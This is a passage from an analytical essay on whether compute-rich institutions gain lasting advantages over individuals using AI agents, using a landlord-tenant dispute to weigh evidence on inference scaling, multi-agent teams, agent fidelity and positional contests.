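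Publishing the weights wouldn't remove the inequality, though. Sharp and colleagues expect computing power and engineering skill to become the limits instead, and better-resourced organisations have more of both.

The safety argument is strongest for restrictions on particular dangerous abilities. It doesn't justify withholding a model's skill at reading leases, and Anthropic doesn't withhold it. The restrictions mainly burden people whose harmless questions an automatic filter flags as dangerous, and Anthropic has already had to revise Fable 5's biology safeguards because they blocked too much.

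Internal-only models are harder to defend on either ground. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company may slow down or hold back. A laboratory that declined to sell such a model but kept using it for its own research would have a private lead, and much of the danger would remain. If it stopped using the model too, the public would be safer and the laboratory would lose that lead.

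## What more computation buys on a single task

Suppose the landlord and the tenant use the same model, and the landlord spends a thousand times as much on their dispute. The second premise holds here only if the extra money makes the landlord's agent noticeably better at that dispute. More spending would help on some kinds of task, but on others an agent stops improving after the first few cents.

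### Ways to spend inference compute

An agent can use more computation on a task in several ways. It can reason for longer before it answers, or attempt the task many times and keep the best attempt. It can search, which means exploring several partial solutions, dropping the weak ones and extending the rest. It can also keep working, using its tools, looking at the results and fixing its own mistakes. Most agents mix these methods. The tenant's agent might think longer about how to use the heating complaint, draft twenty letters and pick the best, or spend the afternoon looking up more rents nearby.

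Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, argues that extra computation stopped helping early reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1, at roughly the longest reasoning they had practised in training, while some recent models keep improving well past that length. Tillman expects the longer reasoning to work best in subjects like maths and hacking, where an agent can tell whether it is making progress.

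### Repeated attempts need a cheap check

If a model has a 1 percent chance of solving a problem on each independent try, its chance of solving it at least once in k tries is 1 − 0.99^k, which is 63 percent for a hundred tries. But somebody still has to pick out the right answer. This takes almost no work if the answer is a computer program with a good set of tests, but judging a hundred drafts of a legal letter may take more work than writing one.

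Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, had models attempt each problem up to 10,000 times. The share of problems solved at least once kept rising up to that limit. When answers couldn't be checked automatically, the researchers chose one by majority vote or by a second model's score, and the gains levelled off after several hundred attempts. A majority vote can't find a correct answer that turns up only a few times in 10,000.

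Even with an automatic check, more attempts help only up to a point if the check sometimes passes wrong answers. Suppose a model is right 20 percent of the time, and the check passes every right answer and 5 percent of the wrong ones. Out of 100 attempts, 20 right answers and 4 wrong ones pass, so an answer that passes is right 83 percent of the time. After 100,000 attempts, it is still 83 percent. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) found this problem in two coding benchmarks with incomplete tests. After counting the harm from accepting wrong answers, it found that the best number of attempts was often below ten. Weaker models also got more wrong answers past the tests, so no number of attempts by them could match one attempt by a strong enough model.

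### The curve of score against expenditure

METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, describes an agent by a curve showing its score at each level of spending, in money, tokens or time. If the curve is log-linear, each tenfold increase in spending adds the same number of points. If it is a power law, each tenfold increase multiplies the score by the same factor. Where the curve plateaus, more spending does not raise the score.

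A log-linear curve can arise simply because some questions are much harder than others. For example, a test might have four equal groups of questions, which a model gets right on one try in 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 respectively. With one attempt per question, the model would solve 3 percent of the test. It would solve 19 percent with ten attempts, 43 percent with a hundred, 68 percent with a thousand and 91 percent with ten thousand. From ten attempts onwards, each tenfold increase adds about 24 points, because the model can then solve most of the next-hardest group. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) gives a similar explanation for the power laws that researchers have found in repeated attempts, tracing them to a small number of extremely difficult questions.

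The shape of the curve also depends on how performance is scored. A percentage score has to flatten before it reaches 100, while the length of task an agent can finish has no upper limit. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) shows that measuring the same progress in these two ways can lead to opposite conclusions about whether small budgets eventually catch up.

Scores also don't show how often each side would win a contest decided by the best single attempt. Suppose one side makes n independent attempts and the other makes m, with the same model. Each attempt is equally likely to be the best, so the first side wins with probability n/(n + m). With a thousand attempts against one, it wins 99.9 percent of the time. Its best attempt may be only slightly better than the other side's, and that small margin matters a great deal in an auction but very little in a benefit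 claim.

Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026) compared four agents with this formula in *When Agents Slow Down*, using 14 open-ended problems, mostly in programming, and up to 100 million tokens per session. At first, the agents typically improved faster than they would have by repeatedly starting over and keeping the best attempt. Later they improved more slowly than that. One possible reason is that an agent commits early to an approach and then uses its remaining tokens to refine it.

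An institution can get around this by starting fresh sessions. On a shape-packing puzzle, three sessions sharing 100 million tokens beat one long session by a margin equivalent to winning 82 percent of comparisons. Ten short sessions did worse than three. The institution can also hire people. In programming contests lasting ten days or more, the best human contestants kept improving for days after the agents had leveled off, and in one contest where the researchers timed both sides, the top ten humans overtook the agents.

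### What happened when researchers raised the limits

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks, with budgets well above the usual ones. They ran six models on five benchmarks in maths, medicine, software and general expert knowledge, and a partly different set on two hacking benchmarks. The table shows the average gain on the first five when the budget rose from the top of its usual range to the largest tested. The last column shows the gain per tenfold increase in budget.

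| Benchmark | Subject | Increase in tokens | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Expert-level maths | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions in many fields | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench | Work at a computer's command line | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Changes to real software | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
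| HealthBench | Medical conversations | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Software engineering seems to gain little from more computation, partly because its usual budgets were already large. TerminalBench's budget rose by only 37 percent, and all six models were still improving at the end. HealthBench shows a much clearer plateau. Its budget rose 625-fold with almost no improvement, and every model had levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens.

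These numbers are rough. The FrontierMath test had only 12 problems, and the gain varied a lot between models. McFadyen and her co-authors used one simple agent design, and they acknowledge that a better one might produce gains on HealthBench.

Feedback made a large difference on some benchmarks. On Humanity's Last Exam, letting the agent submit more answers added 25.2 points when it learned whether each answer was right, and 9.3 when it didn't. On HealthBench, models without feedback often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. A tenant's agent could likewise replace a good letter with a worse one if nobody told it to stop.

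Gains in hacking were among the steadiest. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, based on joint work with the security company Irregular, reports that each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. About 8 percent of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. A run with the 50-million-token limit cost around $10 on average and never more than $60, so an individual could afford one, though perhaps not the hundreds of runs that an institution might make.

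A larger budget also changes how fast AI seems to improve. AISI's 4.7-month doubling time for hacking tasks came from tests capped at 2.5 million tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that with a cap of 50 million, the best models complete, with 80 percent reliability, tasks that take an expert about 14 hours, up from about 2. The higher cap also makes the trend in task length about 60 percent steeper for models released over the past year. If the same correction applied to the 4.7-month figure, the doubling time would be about 2.9 months.

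The trend is steeper because newer models gain more from a large token budget than older ones. So an institution that uses 50 million tokens per task gets a bigger improvement from a new model than a person who uses 2.5 million, even if both switch to it on the same day.

### A thousandfold advantage in numbers

Suppose an agent that spends $1 on a task scores 50 out of 100, and each tenfold increase in spending adds 10 points. The landlord's agent spends $1,000, which is three tenfold increases, so it scores 80. The first extra $9 adds 10 points, the next $90 adds another 10, and the last $900 adds the remaining 10. A tenant whose agent spends $1 can therefore close a third of the gap by spending $9 more.

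Suppose the curve goes flat at $30. The landlord gains 10 × log₁₀(30), or about 15 points, and scores 65, and the other $970 adds nothing. If the tenant can also afford $30, the landlord's advantage on this task disappears, whether the landlord spends $1,000 or $30,000.

If FrontierMath's measured slope held over a thousandfold increase in computation, the advantage would be worth 35 points, while on HealthBench it would be worth a third of a point. The gain in hacking looks larger still when measured by task length. A 20-fold increase in tokens made the longest feasible task about 7 times as long, which fits a power law with an exponent of 0.65. At that rate, a thousandfold increase would make it about 90 times as long. Nobody has tested the maths or hacking figures over so wide a range, and gains may well plateau sooner. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*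 (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) compared models by half-year of release and found diminishing returns in every period.

A rent dispute is probably more like HealthBench than hacking. The tenant's agent can easily check dates, rents and quotations from the lease, but it can only find out whether a letter will persuade the landlord by sending it. The $1.12 job described earlier already uses about 1.3 million tokens, so if the landlord spent its $1,000 on this one letter, most of the money would probably be wasted. But the landlord can better judge whether a letter will work, because it can see which ones worked on its other tenants.

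Extra inference can also make up for a weaker model, which matters to people who rely on open-weight models. On a benchmark of hard science questions, Ruiloba Portilla found that models with a tenth of the training compute needed about 14 times as many tokens to reach the same score (1.6 million instead of 111,300). This may be worthwhile if the weaker model's tokens are cheap enough, but extra inference can no longer make up the difference once that model's score plateaus.

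### Does the best performance cost too much for individuals?

The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025), argued that agents become very expensive near the limit of their abilities. Ord divided the cost of getting an agent to complete a task by the hours a human would need. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute software tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks. The total cost therefore rose from about $10 to $240, roughly 25 times as much for a task less than three times as long. An older model, o3, cost $350 an hour at its limit, compared with $120 an hour for a human engineer.

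Those models are now outdated, and Ord suspected that the prices for OpenAI's models were too high because they were estimates. Even so, if costs always climb this steeply near a model's limit, a person may be able to afford most of what the model can do, while only institutions can pay for its longest tasks.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a response to an essay by Ord, points out that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls quickly. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score 27 percent on FrontierMath, while in December GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Each token cost more, but the total cost still fell to about a third in eight months. Epoch estimates that costs generally fall very roughly five- to tenfold per year, somewhat slower than the 13-fold fall that Roodman estimated. It warns that the fall may slow, because very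 small models may never make good general agents, and that benchmarks may overstate what cheap models can do.

Ord's arithmetic also has a problem. An agent's limit is an average over many tasks, and raising it to two hours requires some successes on much longer tasks. Ord's method divides a budget large enough for those long tasks by the shorter limit. In METR's records of individual runs, GPT-5's successes on tasks of one to two hours had a median cost of $1.29, while Ord's method implies a budget of more than $10. Across successive leading models, successful runs near the limit cost about 3 percent of what a human would charge, with no upward trend. This comparison covers only tasks the models finished, which are probably the cheaper ones, but the trend is also flat when the cost includes failed runs.

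The same help gets cheaper for a tenant each year, but the tenant may not be able to afford the newest model running with as much computation as it can use. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found in *The Price of Progress* that the price of a fixed benchmark score fell five- to tenfold a year, while the cost of running the leading models on the same benchmarks rose three- to 18-fold. Someone with a constant budget gets better help every year but may still fall further behind those who pay for the best.

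### Can a faithful agent beat a stronger one?

A person may have to choose between an agent that is entirely on their side and a more powerful one whose provider has interests of its own. In a simple model, the person's gain is the agent's fidelity times its effectiveness. Fidelity is the share of the agent's work that serves the person's aims, from 0 to 1, and effectiveness is the agent's score on the task.

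In the log-linear example, a faithful agent with $1 of compute has a fidelity of 0.95 and an effectiveness of 50, so the tenant gains 47.5. A platform's agent with $1,000 of compute has an effectiveness of 80. If its fidelity is 0.6, the tenant gains 48, almost the same. If its fidelity is below about 0.59, the tenant gains more from the faithful agent.

If the curve flattens at 65, the platform's agent needs a fidelity of at least 0.73 to compete. If effectiveness follows the power law from the hacking example, the platform's agent is about 90 times as effective, and a fidelity of just over 0.01 is enough to compete. A small faithful agent can therefore win where returns flatten early, but it has little chance where they don't.

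The formula also applies to the landlord. Perhaps a software vendor has tuned the landlord's agent to close deals quickly, because that looks good in sales material. If that leaves the agent with a fidelity of 0.6, the landlord gets 48 of a possible 80. The tenant doesn't necessarily get the other 32, because some of it may go to the vendor.

The model overrates unfaithful agents because it treats misdirected work as useless when it may be harmful. Fogelson and her co-authors make the related point that the expected harm from an AI system that misbehaves is how often it misbehaves times how much damage it does each time, and that more capable systems can do more damage. Suppose each misdirected point reduces the tenant's gain by half a point. The platform's agent misdirects 32 points, so the tenant's gain falls from 48 to 32. The faithful agent misdirects only 2.5, so the gain falls from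 47.5 to about 46. If each misdirected point reduced the gain by 1.5 points, the platform's agent would be no better than having no agent.

Fidelity is also hard to measure, and it may change as compute grows. An agent might use extra compute to follow its instructions more carefully, or a platform might use it to steer people without their noticing. Fidelity can vary by task too. A property website's agent may be reliable at checking a lease for mistakes but much less reliable at advising a tenant whether to move. The tenant could use it for the lease and ask a weaker but more loyal agent about moving.

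## What running many instances buys

In the earlier example where an agent stopped improving at $30, the landlord wasted the other $970. It could have spent that money on more instances to handle other tenants' disputes, work as a team on this one, or prepare material that helps in all of them.

### Many separate tasks

The simplest use of many instances is to give them separate tasks, because they don't need to communicate. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, expects that the hardware used to train a powerful model could run millions of copies of it, each able to work on an unrelated task. A landlord with twice as many flats can run twice as many instances, but having 19,999 others working on separate tasks doesn't make the instance negotiating with one tenant any stronger.

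Running many instances does change which disputes are worth having. Suppose a tenant contests a $15 late fee, and answering would take half an hour of staff time at $40 an hour. The landlord would spend $20 to collect $15, so it drops the fee. If an instance can argue for 50 cents, the landlord will pursue every fee. A tenant with an agent can contest every fee just as cheaply, but a tenant without one loses a leniency that existed only because answering took staff time. Few people have more than a handful of such disputes open at once, so the four instances a good home computer can run would often be enough.

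An institution's output grows in proportion to its instances only if nothing else holds up the work. *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (Naam, 2026) reports that token use per researcher at OpenAI grew 124-fold, while experiments per researcher grew only 1.6-fold. Some of those tokens may have gone into other useful work. Still, a landlord's instances will also spend much of their time waiting for courts, plumbers and tenants.

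### Teams working on one task

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with small teams on six benchmarks, using nine models, the strongest of which were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In some teams the agents worked separately and a program joined their results. In others they debated as equals, reported to an orchestrator, or did both. Single agents and teams had the same tools and total budget of steps. The table shows how much higher or lower the teams scored, relative to the single agent.

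| Benchmark | Kind of work | Single agent's score | Worst team | Best team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent | Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +81% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding information on websites | 31.8% | −35% | +9% |
| Workbench | Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% | +6% |
| Terminal-Bench | Work at a command line | 34.4% | −19% | +2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing software | 52.2% | −15% | −2% |
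| PlanCraft | Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −70% | −39% |

Using several agents helped with financial analysis because one could read the news while another read company filings and a third looked at operations. The Minecraft tasks, by contrast, are short chains of steps. A single agent made a wall in three steps by looking up the recipe, placing the stone and crafting the wall. A team had one agent research the recipe and another check the inventory, which every agent could already see, and spent much of its budget on messages.

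Across all six benchmarks, using a team lowered performance by an average of 0.3 percent. Teams tended to do worse than a single agent where that agent already succeeded more than about 45 percent of the time. That threshold is only a rule of thumb, since the statistical model behind it explained about 37 percent of the variation in results it had not been fitted to.

Later studies also report poor results for teams. Fu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Agents Help?*, ran six team designs on ten benchmarks with the older model GPT-4.1, and five of the six scored below a single agent. One of the five, ChatEval, used 4.34 times as many tokens as the single agent. In a sample of 371 school maths problems, its discussions changed 36 right answers to wrong ones and only 6 wrong answers to right ones.

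*PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) re-examined nine published studies. In 53 of the 123 comparisons where a team had beaten one quick attempt by a single agent, the advantage disappeared when the single agent could make several attempts and take a majority vote. In one of the studies, a single attempt scored 67.0 percent on average, a debate among five agents scored 71.5 percent, and a vote over five attempts scored 74.7 percent. The vote used only the debaters' opening answers, so the debate used extra compute and made the result worse.

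Tran and Kiela (2026) likewise found in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* that a single agent matched or beat teams when both used the same number of thinking tokens. They expect teams to become competitive when one agent can't make good use of all the text it's given, which could easily happen in a large lawsuit.

Some of these studies limited a team to the budget of a single agent, a limit that an institution with a thousand times the tenant's compute need not accept. But spending more doesn't reliably help. Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026) tested GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 on a coding benchmark, each at two levels of reasoning effort. The teams cost 1.8 to 5.1 times as much as single agents, and the difference in score was statistically significant in only one of the four settings.

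Training a model for teamwork seems to work better. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a mid-sized model to run as a "CEO" and up to eight specialists, all rewarded for the shared result. On olympiad-level proofs, the full organisation scored 39.0 percent, compared with 23.8 percent for a single agent running the same model. Coding did not improve. Two models without this training each did worse on 12 of 16 benchmarks when put into the same organisation.

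The trained team mainly gained speed. Across 12 benchmarks, a single agent with the same number of tokens reached a similar average score but took about three times as long.

A very large task may be feasible only if many agents work on it at once. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Zhang, Peng et al., 2026) describes 1,000 agents that reproduced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. The agents wrote about 2 billion tokens, which would take one agent more than two years at 30 tokens a second. At Fable 5.2's list price, the output alone would cost about $80,000. OpenAI ran around 10,000 agents at once in the group that made its final proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A rent dispute doesn't need that much work, but a lawsuit with millions of documents might, and so might answering every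 clause of a bill before a vote.

### Why a team's gains run out

Some steps can't start until others have finished. If a share F of the work can be divided among N agents and the rest has to be done in order, the team is 1/((1 − F) + F/N) times as fast as one agent. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. When 90 percent of the work can be divided, ten agents are 5.3 times as fast as one and a thousand are 9.9 times as fast. No number of agents can reach ten times. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) adds a term for coordination losses, which lowers the speedup further.

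Scheduling agents' work to overlap can save time. *Streaming Communication in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) tested a chain of 64 agents with 64 steps each, in which an agent could start on its predecessor's first results before the rest were ready. In theory, the 4,096 steps then take as long as 127 would in sequence, a 32-fold speedup. The measured speedup was 26.9-fold. Less of a negotiation can overlap, because the landlord has to wait for the tenant's reply.

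Adding agents also adds coordination work. A team of n agents contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is 28 pairs for 8 agents and 499,500 for 1,000. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) had teams of up to 32 agents build web applications and found that token use per agent was lowest in teams of around eight. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), most models completed more tasks in total when the team grew from 10 agents to 20, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's efficiency fell from 99.8 to 73.2 percent.

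Good organisation removes much of this overhead. Claude's early attempts at the Fermat proof failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project. The 1,000-agent team, with one lead and 999 helpers, used an ordinary shared database to claim tasks and record finished work. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* reports that the software company Cursor also found it hard to coordinate hundreds of agents. Cursor later ran thousands of them for a week to build a web browser.

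Identical copies also tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose N agents each estimate a fair rent, and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ. Averaging their estimates is as good as averaging N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones. If ρ is 0.1, a thousand agents are equivalent to 9.9 independent ones, and adding more can never raise that number above 10. This is Amdahl's formula again, with ρ in place of 1 − F. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) proposes a way to estimate from a small pilot whether a real team has such a ceiling.

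Agreement among copies is therefore weak evidence that they are right. *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026) reports an experiment in which agents converged on one of two meaningless options with no reward for doing so. Mixing different models helps, and an institution can afford that more easily than an individual can. Without such a mix, if the landlord's agents all misread the same clause, the landlord makes that mistake 20,000 times, and the first tenant to notice can tell the others.

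### Preparation that helps in every case

An instance that works out which lease clauses courts have struck down can save its notes for every other instance. Suppose spending S dollars on this preparation improves the result of each case by a ln S dollars, where a is larger for cases that benefit more from preparation. The gain is zero at S = $1, so the formula measures improvement over minimal preparation.

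If spending S dollars on preparation brings in a ln S dollars per case, a party with N similar cases gains Na ln S in total but pays S only once. Its net gain, Na ln S − S, is greatest when the last dollar spent brings in one dollar, so Na/S = 1 and S = Na. For a party with one case, the best amount is S = a. If a is $1, a party with a million cases spends $1,000,000 on preparation and a party with one case spends $1.

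If an institution spends $1 million of compute on preparation and reuses it across a million cases, it spends $1 per case. A person who spends $1 on their own case matches that rate but has only a millionth of the preparation. Reuse therefore answers one objection to the first premise, that institutions would have to spread their compute too thinly for it to matter.

The large party's advantage in results is much smaller than its advantage in spending. It does better by a ln N per case, which is $13.82 here, and every tenfold increase in the number of cases adds another 2.3a. For the landlord with 20,000 flats and an a of $20, the best budget is $400,000, which is worth $198 more per flat than the tenant's $20 budget. If preparation stopped helping after $1,000, the landlord's lead would shrink to $78 per flat.

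The 1,000 agents that worked on the Fermat proof reused 47 smaller results that Anthropic's agents had proved for an earlier version, and they needed a third of the tokens. They also ran a newer model, so reuse explains only part of the saving. Companies that often go to court have long had a similar advantage. Sharp and colleagues describe a stronger version in which a dominant firm's data improves its agents, and the better agents attract more users, who supply more data.

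The best reply is that a company supplying personal agents also has many cases. If it serves a million tenants, it has 50 times as many cases as the landlord, so it should prepare more. This works only if the cases are similar, since a lesson about rent law in Chicago may be useless in Leeds. Users also have to let the company learn from their letters and settlements, some of which may be confidential.

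The reply can still hold when these conditions are far from fully met. Suppose a tenth of the million users have a rent dispute in a given year, half of those users allow sharing, and one in 25 of the remaining cases falls under the relevant local law. That leaves 2,000 usable cases. Preparing for 2,000 cases improves each tenant's position by 7.6a compared with preparing alone, while the landlord gains 9.9a. If the company can also collect only a tenth of the benefit in fees, while the landlord keeps every extra dollar of rent, the company would prepare as if it had 200 cases, and each tenant would still gain 5.3a.

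A conflict of interest is more serious. The company may earn more from landlords than from tenants, which would give it little reason to build something that costs landlords money. It could even use what it learns from tenants to improve the agents it sells to landlords, and then pooling their cases would leave tenants worse off. A tenants' union could avoid the conflict by running its own library of arguments, although it would probably have fewer cases to learn from.

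### Whose agents coordinate better?

Kulveit argues that even if corporations had more agents but not better ones, their agents would share information and strategy seamlessly, while agents serving people with different goals would struggle to act together. "Seamlessly" is too strong, because agents with a shared goal often got in each other's way in the experiments above. But an institution can train its agents on one shared reward, as Zarov and colleagues did, and give them all the same database. Personal agents have no single reward that all the people they serve would accept.

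One commenter replied that personal agents with shared values could coordinate much better than human negotiators. That may also be true, because the commenter compares them with people, while Kulveit compares them with a corporation's agents. Three hundred tenants with the same broken boiler might take months to find each other, but their agents could do it in an afternoon.

Tenants' agents may also have more to tell each other. The landlord's instances may all be reading the same files, while each tenant's agent knows something the others don't. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi shows that when agents all have the same information, talking can't give them any more, though it may help them think. But agents still have to use what they hear. When Sajjadi Mohammadabadi split the evidence for a question among debating agents running an open-weight model, the agents did worse than random guessing among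 the four possible answers.

Conflicting goals are harder to fix than missing information. Suppose 100 tenants refuse a $70 rent increase, and the landlord will give in only if at least 60 hold out. The landlord can offer a $20 increase to the first 41 who sign. An agent loyal to one tenant has good reason to accept, especially if it expects the others to. The landlord's instances never face this choice because they all work for the same principal. The tenants' agents could prevent these separate deals by signing a binding agreement before the offer arrives, if the law allows one and every tenant trusts it enough to sign.

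## When relative strength matters and when good enough will do

The third premise is that, for the outcomes at stake, people lose out when an opponent's agent is better than theirs. For some other tasks, a landlord can have much better agents than its tenants without harming them. A tenant who needs help with a tax return, for example, gets the same help however many instances the landlord runs.

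### Absolute capability and positional contests

The economist Fred Hirsch drew a similar distinction in the 1970s. His book *Social Limits to Growth* introduced the idea of a positional good, whose value to one person depends on how much of it other people have. Economic growth can give everyone enough to eat, but it can't give everyone a better job than their neighbours. In medieval San Gimignano, in Tuscany, rich families built about eighty towers to show off their power, and each new tower raised one family's standing and lowered everyone else's.

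When no opponent is resisting, only absolute capability matters, so it makes sense to ask whether an agent is good enough. In a positional contest, last year's agent may no longer be good enough if the other side has a better one.

An agent explaining a diagnosis only has to be good enough to get it right. If it explains a patient's scan correctly, the patient loses nothing when the hospital's agent has a thousand times the compute. Relative strength matters only if the patient later competes with other people for the same specialist's next free appointment. A good enough agent can also fill in a tax form for someone with one salary and no unusual deductions. Someone who claims doubtful deductions is in a contest with the tax office, which may have agents looking for returns to audit.

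Bidding for a flat is mostly positional. If 50 people apply for one flat and all have agents that write flawless applications, 49 still lose. An agent can provide an absolute benefit by finding a suitable flat in an area the tenant hadn't considered.

The outcome of a lawsuit depends partly on the relative strength of the two sides. *Truth, Effort, and the Legal Battle* (Hirshleifer and Osborne, 2001) models success in court as depending on who was really at fault and on how much effort each side invests. In this model, how close the result comes to justice depends on how decisive effort is compared with the facts.

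In chess, whether a computer is good enough depends on the opponent. A cheap phone can beat the world champion, as Fogelson and colleagues point out, so phones have been good enough for years against people, but not against a stronger engine on a server. A tenant's agent might likewise easily outperform an overworked clerk in the landlord's office, then do badly once the landlord replaces the clerk with an agent.

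Most everyday requests to an agent are probably more like the diagnosis than the flat. But the objection is about power, which Hirsch counted as a positional good. Personal agents could therefore make people healthier and better informed, as Krier hopes, while institutions still gained power over them.

### The argument that small budgets catch up

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that models built on small budgets will end up nearly as capable as the best ones. They start from a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text. Loss falls as training compute C rises, but more and more slowly:

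L(C) = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

The 1.7 is the part of the loss that no amount of compute removes. They compare a developer who always spends $1,000 on training with one who starts at $1,000 and spends 3.57 times as much each year. Both benefit from cheaper hardware, which improves by a factor of 1.4 a year, and from better algorithms, which make the same computation go 2.8 times as far each year. If C₀ is the compute that $1,000 buys at the start, the gap in loss after t years is

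1070 × [(1.4 × 2.8)^t × C₀]^(−0.155) − 1070 × [(1.4 × 2.8 × 3.57)^t × C₀]^(−0.155)

With their starting value of 10²⁰ operations, the gap is 0.12 after one year and peaks at 0.20 after a little over three. After ten years it falls to 0.09, although the larger developer by then spends about $336 million and the smaller still spends $1,000. Both are approaching the same floor, and the larger developer has less and less room to improve.

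The timing depends heavily on the exponent. With an older estimate of 0.057 instead of 0.155, the gap takes about ten years to peak. The growth rates also can't last forever. After 20 years the larger developer would be spending about $113 trillion on one model, roughly the world's annual economic output. Gundlach and colleagues found that stopping the growth in investment after five years made little difference to the gap.

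People who rent a model, as most do, should catch up faster than those who train one. Gundlach and his co-authors estimate that the effective size of the model a user can rent at a fixed price per token grows ninefold each year. A model ten times larger has typically been trained with 100 times the compute, so a user on a constant budget can soon afford the largest model available. Their evidence from real models is mixed. On a test of knowledge and reasoning, models priced at $0.50 to $1 per million tokens had come much closer to the best available. But the gap between models of a fixed size and the best models seemed to be constant or growing.

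A small gap in loss can also hide a large gap in ability. Very little of the text on the internet is arithmetic, so a model that can't add predicts that text only slightly worse. Gundlach and his co-authors give a formula for how much text an ideal observer would need to tell, with 95 percent confidence, which of two models predicts better. At the peak gap of 0.20, the observer would need about 13 tokens. After 20 years, when the gap is only 0.012, it would need about 220, still no more than a longish paragraph. They accept that their conclusion may fail in adversarial settings, where an agent can win by steering its opponent into situations the opponent doesn't know.

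### Meek and mighty metrics

Fogelson and colleagues, a group that includes the earlier paper's three authors, asked which other measures of performance behave like loss. Suppose two developers' effective compute grows exponentially, one faster than the other. A metric is "meek" if the gap between their scores shrinks to zero in the long run, whatever the two growth rates. Otherwise the metric is "mighty". Both definitions assume that the score changes smoothly as compute rises and never falls.

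The gap between a faster and a slower developer eventually narrows on any metric with an upper limit. A percentage score can't go above 100, for example, so the faster developer runs out of points to gain while the slower one keeps improving towards the same limit.

A metric with no upper limit can also be meek, but only if it grows extremely slowly. Suppose effective compute grows 14-fold a year for one developer and 3.92-fold for the other, as in the loss example. If the score is log C (using natural logarithms), the faster developer's lead widens by 1.27 every year. If the score is log log C, the lead settles at about 0.66. Log log C marks the boundary, since an unbounded metric with reasonably regular growth is meek if and only if P(C)/log log C goes to zero, where P(C) is the score at compute C. Going from 10²⁰ operations to 10⁴⁰ adds only 0.69 to log log C, so an unbounded metric that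 anyone cares about will almost certainly grow faster than that and be mighty.

The gap between two agents can shrink by one measure and grow by another. Suppose an agent gets each step of a task wrong with probability ε. The longest task it can finish half the time has about 0.69/ε steps. If a rich agent errs on 1 percent of steps and a poor one on 2 percent, their error rates differ by one percentage point, and the rich agent can manage 69 steps to the poor one's 34. Suppose that some years later the rich agent errs on 0.01 percent of steps and the poor one on 0.1 percent. The gap in error rates has shrunk to 0.09 percentage points, but the gap in task length has grown from 35 steps to more than 6,000.

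Fogelson and colleagues did a similar calculation with METR's data on the length of tasks AI models can complete. They compared the leading models with a hypothetical model whose developer kept spending at the level of GPT-4 in March 2023. With their constants, the leading model's advantage on a one-hour task peaks at about 34 percentage points in late 2026 and falls to about 3 points by early 2033. Over the same period, its advantage in task length grows from about 5 hours to about 14,000 hours, or seven years of full-time work. They present these as stylised estimates, which assume that task length doubles every seven months.

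A small difference in error rate can be worth much more to an accountancy firm than to any one client. If an agent gets 99 percent of tax returns right, a person who files one a year can expect a mistake once a century, so a better agent is hardly worth paying for. A firm that files a million returns would have 10,000 mistakes to deal with, and an agent that was right 99.99 percent of the time would cut that to 100. The firm can gain from the better agent without its clients losing anything.

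Fogelson and colleagues acknowledge that their framework doesn't cover positional rewards, because those depend on several competitors' abilities at once. If a government gives a contract to whichever bidder has the best agent, the bidder with the most compute might win every time, even if its lead shrinks to almost nothing. Evidence that benchmark scores are converging therefore doesn't refute the third premise, which depends on how often the stronger side wins.

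### From compute ratios to odds

A simple formula for this is

p = r^b / (1 + r^b)

where p is the stronger side's chance of winning, r is the compute ratio and b is the contest exponent. The table gives p for several values.

| Contest exponent | 10 times the compute | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.9% | 99.9% | 99.9999% |
| 0.5 | 76.0% | 96.9% | 99.9% |
| 0.1 | 55.7% | 66.6% | 79.9% |
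| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |

A side with a millionth of its opponent's compute has almost no chance of winning if the exponent is 1, but it wins one time in five if the exponent is 0.1. Krier and Kulveit disagree partly about which row of the table describes the disputes that matter.

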